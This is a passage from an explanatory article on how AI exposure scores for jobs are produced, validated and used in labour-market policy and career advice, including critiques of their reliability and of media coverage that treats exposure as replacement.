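Luca Mouchel, Pierre Bouquet and Yossi Sheffi propose a different remedy in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, a position paper from May 2026. They argue that scores used in policy should not rest on a model's unaided judgement. Researchers should be able to see the evidence behind each label and repeat the ratings as AI changes. The authors built a system to show that this is practical:

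1. They collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, along with 19,000 abstracts of research on AI and work.
2. For each of O\*NET's 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, software searched this collection using the job title, job description, related activities and task statement. It kept up to six of the most relevant passages.
3. The researchers added six facts about the occupation from O\*NET's surveys, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion and how much responsibility it carries for other people's safety.
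4. Three models with downloadable weights (Qwen3, Ministral and Gemma 4) split the task into smaller steps, rated each step and then gave the task one label, with a short explanation that identified any passages they had used.

If the search found nothing relevant, the model had to report this and apply the rubric without evidence. To calculate occupation scores, the researchers weighted each task by its estimated share of the job, based on how often workers reported doing it.

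The method made the labels much more stable. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels when models worked without evidence, but fewer than 1.6% when they had it. The labels are therefore more reliable, but they could still be wrong, because a model that reads the same misleading article every time will also give stable answers.

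The researchers tested the validity of their occupation scores by comparing them with Anthropic's measure of Claude use. Adding evidence raised the correlation by 3.5% for Gemma, 4% for Qwen and 9.2% for Ministral. It also lowered the scores, bringing them closer to recorded use, which the researchers interpret as correcting inflated estimates. But AI may be able to do work that people rarely use it for, so a score closer to current use is not necessarily a better measure of exposure.

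The other main test covered only tasks where adding evidence had changed the label. Prometheus, a model designed to judge other models' answers, preferred the evidence-based label in a large majority of cases. It also saw the explanations, so it may have favoured labels whose explanations cited sources. Five human judges saw only the two labels, in random order, so the explanations could not influence them. A majority of them preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of 200 cases and the unaided label in 24.3%.

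The human result is the stronger of the two, but all five judges were authors or members of their research group, and they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.36. The paper's abstract reports over 72% for both automatic and human judges, which fits the human result only if that figure excludes cases where the vote favoured neither label.

### Where the evidence runs out

The search found relevant news passages for at least one task in only about 60% of occupations, and coverage was especially thin in construction and production. In the remaining occupations, the ratings still depended on the model's own judgement, aided by the O\*NET facts and the instruction to split up the task. Yahoo and Forbes supplied 57% of the articles. Business news often reports what companies hope AI will do, so these articles can bring into the ratings the same public story about AI that makes unaided ratings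 suspect.

The models disagreed even when given the same passages as evidence. Gemma scored customer service representatives at 50%, Qwen at 54% and Ministral at 88%. The models still had to decide what the passages implied for each task.

The team's follow-up, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, found weaker benefits. Its search returned at least one passage for 99.6% of tasks, but some passages were not useful, such as articles about career counselling for a neuropsychologist's task of counselling families. With seven models, adding the passages, job facts and reasoning instructions did not improve how well the scores separated tasks that people use Claude for from other tasks (the AUC was 0.81 without them and 0.80 with them). The scores also became slightly worse at separating physical tasks from the rest, with the AUC falling from 0.92 to 0.89.

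The additions raised the correlation between occupation scores and Claude use from 0.60 to 0.66. The rank correlation barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.70, so the improvement came from changes in the distances between occupations' scores rather than in their order. The authors conclude that the added context mainly changes the level of the scores.

The researchers also became more cautious about using judges. During development, they had three large AI models and four people choose between their labels and others, but they did not treat the results as evidence because they had picked cases where their own labels had a visible advantage. The AI judges might also have preferred those labels simply because they shared the beliefs of the models that produced them. This second concern applies equally to the automatic comparisons in the May paper.

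They suggest that a fairer test would be a preregistered comparison, with its method fixed in advance, on a random sample of disputed tasks labelled by people with experience in the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues called for labels from such people in 2023. A chemistry lecturer would know how much time goes into preparing a lecture and how much into delivering it, which a news article or a one-sentence task statement is unlikely to reveal. But the models' labels might better reflect what current AI can do, so the human labellers would also need experience using AI in their own work.

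## Use of the scores in policy and career advice

Governments, training agencies and career advisers already use exposure scores, although researchers haven't settled how accurate they are. Lund and colleagues, who work for the research arm of the AI company Cohere, traced the 2023 scores after publication and found that people who reuse them do not always repeat the original authors' warnings.

### How the 80% figure spread

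The best-known estimate from 2023 is that about 80% of American workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed to AI. The International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the European Parliament have cited the 2023 findings, and proposals in the US Senate refer to them, according to Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), a summary of Lund and colleagues' work.

Policymakers want to know which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, but the 80% figure only describes what a language model from early 2023, with some added software, could speed up in American jobs. Quoted alone, the figure also omits Eloundou and colleagues' most serious warning, that if a list of tasks does not represent how people do most of the work in an occupation, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". For example, an accountant's task list might include preparing a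 tax return but leave out knowing which client tends to forget a bank account.

Lund and colleagues suspect that this explains why the AI models in Yin and colleagues' study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Those jobs depend heavily on judgement and relationships, which task lists describe poorly. This may partly explain the disagreement, but the models also disagreed about accountants, who mostly do desk work.

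Cohere's own summary describes exposure as the share of core tasks that AI could perform, but the study measures the share that AI could speed up. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models' score on an index of AI capability has risen by 26% since GPT-4. The summary gives this as a gap of 26 percentage points, but the index is not a percentage.

Some publications use the 2023 scores only at second hand. Lund and colleagues' map of later work includes a February 2026 Brookings Institution article on how AI may change the career paths that lead to better jobs. The article is connected to the scores through a study of workers' capacity to adapt and Anthropic's study of observed exposure. Readers who want the original warnings have to follow the references in one of those two studies.

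Researchers outside the United States have been more careful. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard had to match American occupation codes to international ones, so it could include only occupations with a clean match. Serôdio's British study had to assume that certain American and British occupations were equivalent. Lund and colleagues note that the researchers acknowledged the problem in both cases.

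### Official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used the AIOE scores, and later the 2023 scores, to choose which occupations to investigate for its ten-year employment projections. A high score does not by itself lower a projection. According to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff generally adjust projections conservatively, where they find convincing evidence for a change.

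Some highly exposed fields are projected to grow faster than average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow 3.5% between 2025 and 2035 (*Employment Projections*, 2026). The trade publication TechInformed reports projected growth of 7% for computer and mathematical occupations and 35% for data scientists.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also began publishing its own exposure categories, which combine five theoretical and observed measures. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) includes many of the warnings that other users of the scores leave out. The categories are not estimates of AI adoption, productivity or worker replacement, and they don't distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that does their work. The theoretical measures assume AI no more recent than mid-2023, and the agency acknowledges that labels produced by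 AI depend on the model and the prompt.

The categories only show how occupations compare with one another, so using them doesn't require knowing whether average exposure is 14% or 51%. Changing the rater could still move an occupation near a boundary into another category.

Journalists can easily turn an official list of exposed jobs into a story about job losses. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the agency had flagged as exposed. Employment in the group fell by 0.2%, or about 20,000 jobs, between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople had heavy losses, but medical secretaries and assistants, in the same group, were growing fast. A one-year comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other influences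 on these jobs.

In July 2026, California's employment agency, EDD, launched a tracker that uses exposure measures to follow unemployment claims by workers in more and less exposed occupations. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, the tracker shows more claims from highly exposed workers who are highly educated, work in technology or work in San Francisco. The tracker's creators caution that other economic changes could explain the pattern. Sorting the same claims by several models' scores would show whether the pattern also depends on which model scored the occupations. The state has also put nearly $750,000 towards an AI strategy for its 45 local workforce boards, which provide job training.

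### What researchers recommend

Yin and her co-authors want every study that uses AI-rated scores to report results from several models, according to Northwestern University. In IZA World of Labor, Yin still considers the scores useful, but she asks researchers to publish a range instead of a single figure and advises policymakers not to base retraining priorities on one model's estimate.

Suppose a training agency is deciding whether to fund courses for accountants. Claude's ratings would support the idea, and Gemini's would support it much less. If the agency used only one model's scores, it would not know how much the answer depended on the choice of model. Comparing several would let it first help occupations that rank high in all of them, and look for other evidence about accountants, such as falling numbers of job adverts. The comparison would still not reveal errors that all the models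 share.

Equitable Growth is blunter and calls the scores "conjecture" rather than measurements. It still considers them useful until better data are available, including as a rough guide to where the government might direct support. It argues that nobody can know whether the scores are correct because the predictions cannot yet be compared with evidence. That is fair for the levels but too strong for the rankings, which researchers have compared with surveys of AI use.

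The ILO brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* recommends treating the scores as "early warning indicators" of jobs whose tasks may change. The scores cannot show whether firms will find AI profitable, how fast firms will adopt it, or what will happen to wages and employment. The ILO therefore wants governments to combine them with labour force data and surveys of AI adoption. The brief is less consistent about reskilling. It says in the introduction that the scores help set priorities for investment in reskilling, but warns in the key points against using them to predict reskilling needs.

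A low score can also mislead. The brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their jobs when offices switched to computers, even though nobody had invented a machine to repair typewriters. A score based on whether a computer could do their work would have missed this.

Lund and colleagues would rely less on prediction. They recommend preparing for several scenarios and deciding in advance what would trigger each response. An agency could, for instance, offer accountants extra help once their unemployment claims passed a set level, whatever their exposure score. But help would arrive only after some people had lost their jobs, and retraining takes time. Scores could still help the agency decide which occupations to watch.

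Exposure also differs from vulnerability. Lund and colleagues cite research by Manning and co-authors, who combined exposure with workers' savings, transferable skills, age and ability to move, and found that workers in highly exposed occupations tended to be better able to adapt. An agency that distributed money by exposure alone could therefore give much of it to people who need it less.

Lund and colleagues also recommend newer measures, including Dominski and Lee's index, which rates jobs at several stages of AI progress. Dominski and Lee report that a 10-point rise in exposure on this index goes with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. If the relationship were linear, two occupations 50 points apart would differ by 28 to 43 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with Ogut and Yin's estimate of about a quarter of a percentage point per standard deviation, although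 the two studies may define employment differently. AI models also rated the jobs for this index, so it may depend on the choice of model.

### Choosing a career

Steele and Cruz compared seven exposure measures in July 2026 to help students and people changing careers. One was their own, based on records of Claude and ChatGPT use. Two others predate chatbots. Frey and Osborne estimated in 2017 how likely whole jobs were to be automated, and Brynjolfsson and co-authors asked crowd workers in 2018 how suitable work activities were for machine learning.

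The measures mostly ranked jobs differently. Steele and Cruz's measure had a correlation of 0.89 with Anthropic's observed exposure, but both use Claude data, so this is weak evidence that either is right. The 2023 scores and the AIOE also agreed fairly well. Webb's patent score and the two older measures agreed little with one another or with the newer ones. The table shows the two most exposed occupations in six of the seven measures.

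| Measure | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Steele and Cruz (AI use) | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |
| 2023 scores (GPT-4's automation ratings) | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
| AIOE (human abilities) | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner |
| Webb (patents) | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
| Brynjolfsson and co-authors (machine learning) | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
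| Frey and Osborne (whole jobs) | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |

The measures differ even on whether well-paid jobs are more exposed. In the ILO brief, the correlation between exposure and wages ranges from −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's measure to 0.54 for an earlier version of the AIOE.

Steele and Cruz's solution is to average five of the measures. They leave out Frey and Osborne's because its results are very unusual, and Anthropic's because it is very similar to their own. They then divide occupations at the median pay and median exposure. Healthcare practice, which includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, has the most jobs with above-median pay and below-median exposure. Most jobs in finance, computing, engineering and law have above-median pay and exposure.

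This average depends less on the choice of AI model than most scores do, because only one of its five parts consists of an AI model's ratings. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude or Gemini would directly change only a fifth of it. But the parts measure different things, and a job can get a middling average because it ranks near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another. Splitting at the median also means that about half of all occupations will always count as highly exposed, however capable AI is.

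Steele and Cruz's own measure also includes some large assumptions, based on judgement rather than measurements of what AI did. About 85% of tasks had no recorded Claude use, and they assumed that AI could do 5% of each. For the most heavily used tasks, they generally assumed 80%.

Judging by the recent measures, some of an accountant's work will probably change, but the scores don't show how much, or whether an accountant would be safer as a lawyer. Moving to a related job may not help either. The ILO brief places accountants among the exposed occupations that share many skills with others, so accountants who lose their jobs could increase competition for work in auditing and compliance.

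The score also describes an occupation as a whole rather than any one person in it. Suppose AI could speed up half of the tasks on the accounting list. One accountant might spend 80% of the week on those tasks and another 20%, but both would have the same score. Bick and colleagues found that people in the same job also differ in their actual use of AI.

High exposure does not determine what will happen to demand. Steele and Cruz cite American bank tellers, whose numbers grew between 1975 and 2010 despite the spread of cash machines. Banks opened more branches, and tellers spent more time selling financial products. After mobile banking arrived, teller jobs fell by two-thirds. An exposure score for cash handling would not have predicted the growth, its timing, or the shift in tellers' work toward sales.

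Yin told the Wall Street Journal that she "personally would not rely on just one measure" when deciding whether to change jobs or what degree a child should choose.

### From "exposed" to "replaced"

Many press accounts described Yin and colleagues' study as being about which jobs AI will eliminate. Northwestern University's list of coverage includes the headline *AI Can't Agree on Which Jobs AI Might Destroy*. Business Today used the word "exposed" in its headline, but its article said the models disagreed over which jobs were most at risk from automation, and that Claude rated accountants as highly vulnerable to disruption. Index.vn described the scores as a job's "exposure to replacement".

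The study did not measure any of this. Claude's high score for accountants means that it judged AI able to speed up much of their work. The score does not predict that firms will employ fewer accountants.

Journalists used stronger language, and so did the title of Yin's IZA World of Labor piece, which refers to "AI job risk". Such wording was already common before the study appeared. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* (2026) reported that web designers and secretaries were more at risk than janitors, although it also discussed which workers might find it easier to adapt.

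Some journalists skip the scores and ask chatbots directly. In *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity to rank the 10 jobs*, a Tom's Guide writer asked the four chatbots which jobs AI was most likely to replace and reported where they agreed. Answering that question requires predicting what employers will do, which the exposure rubric does not require.

The same article cites a YouGov survey from summer 2026, in which 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI. People don't always know why an employer cut their job, so the true figure could be higher or lower.
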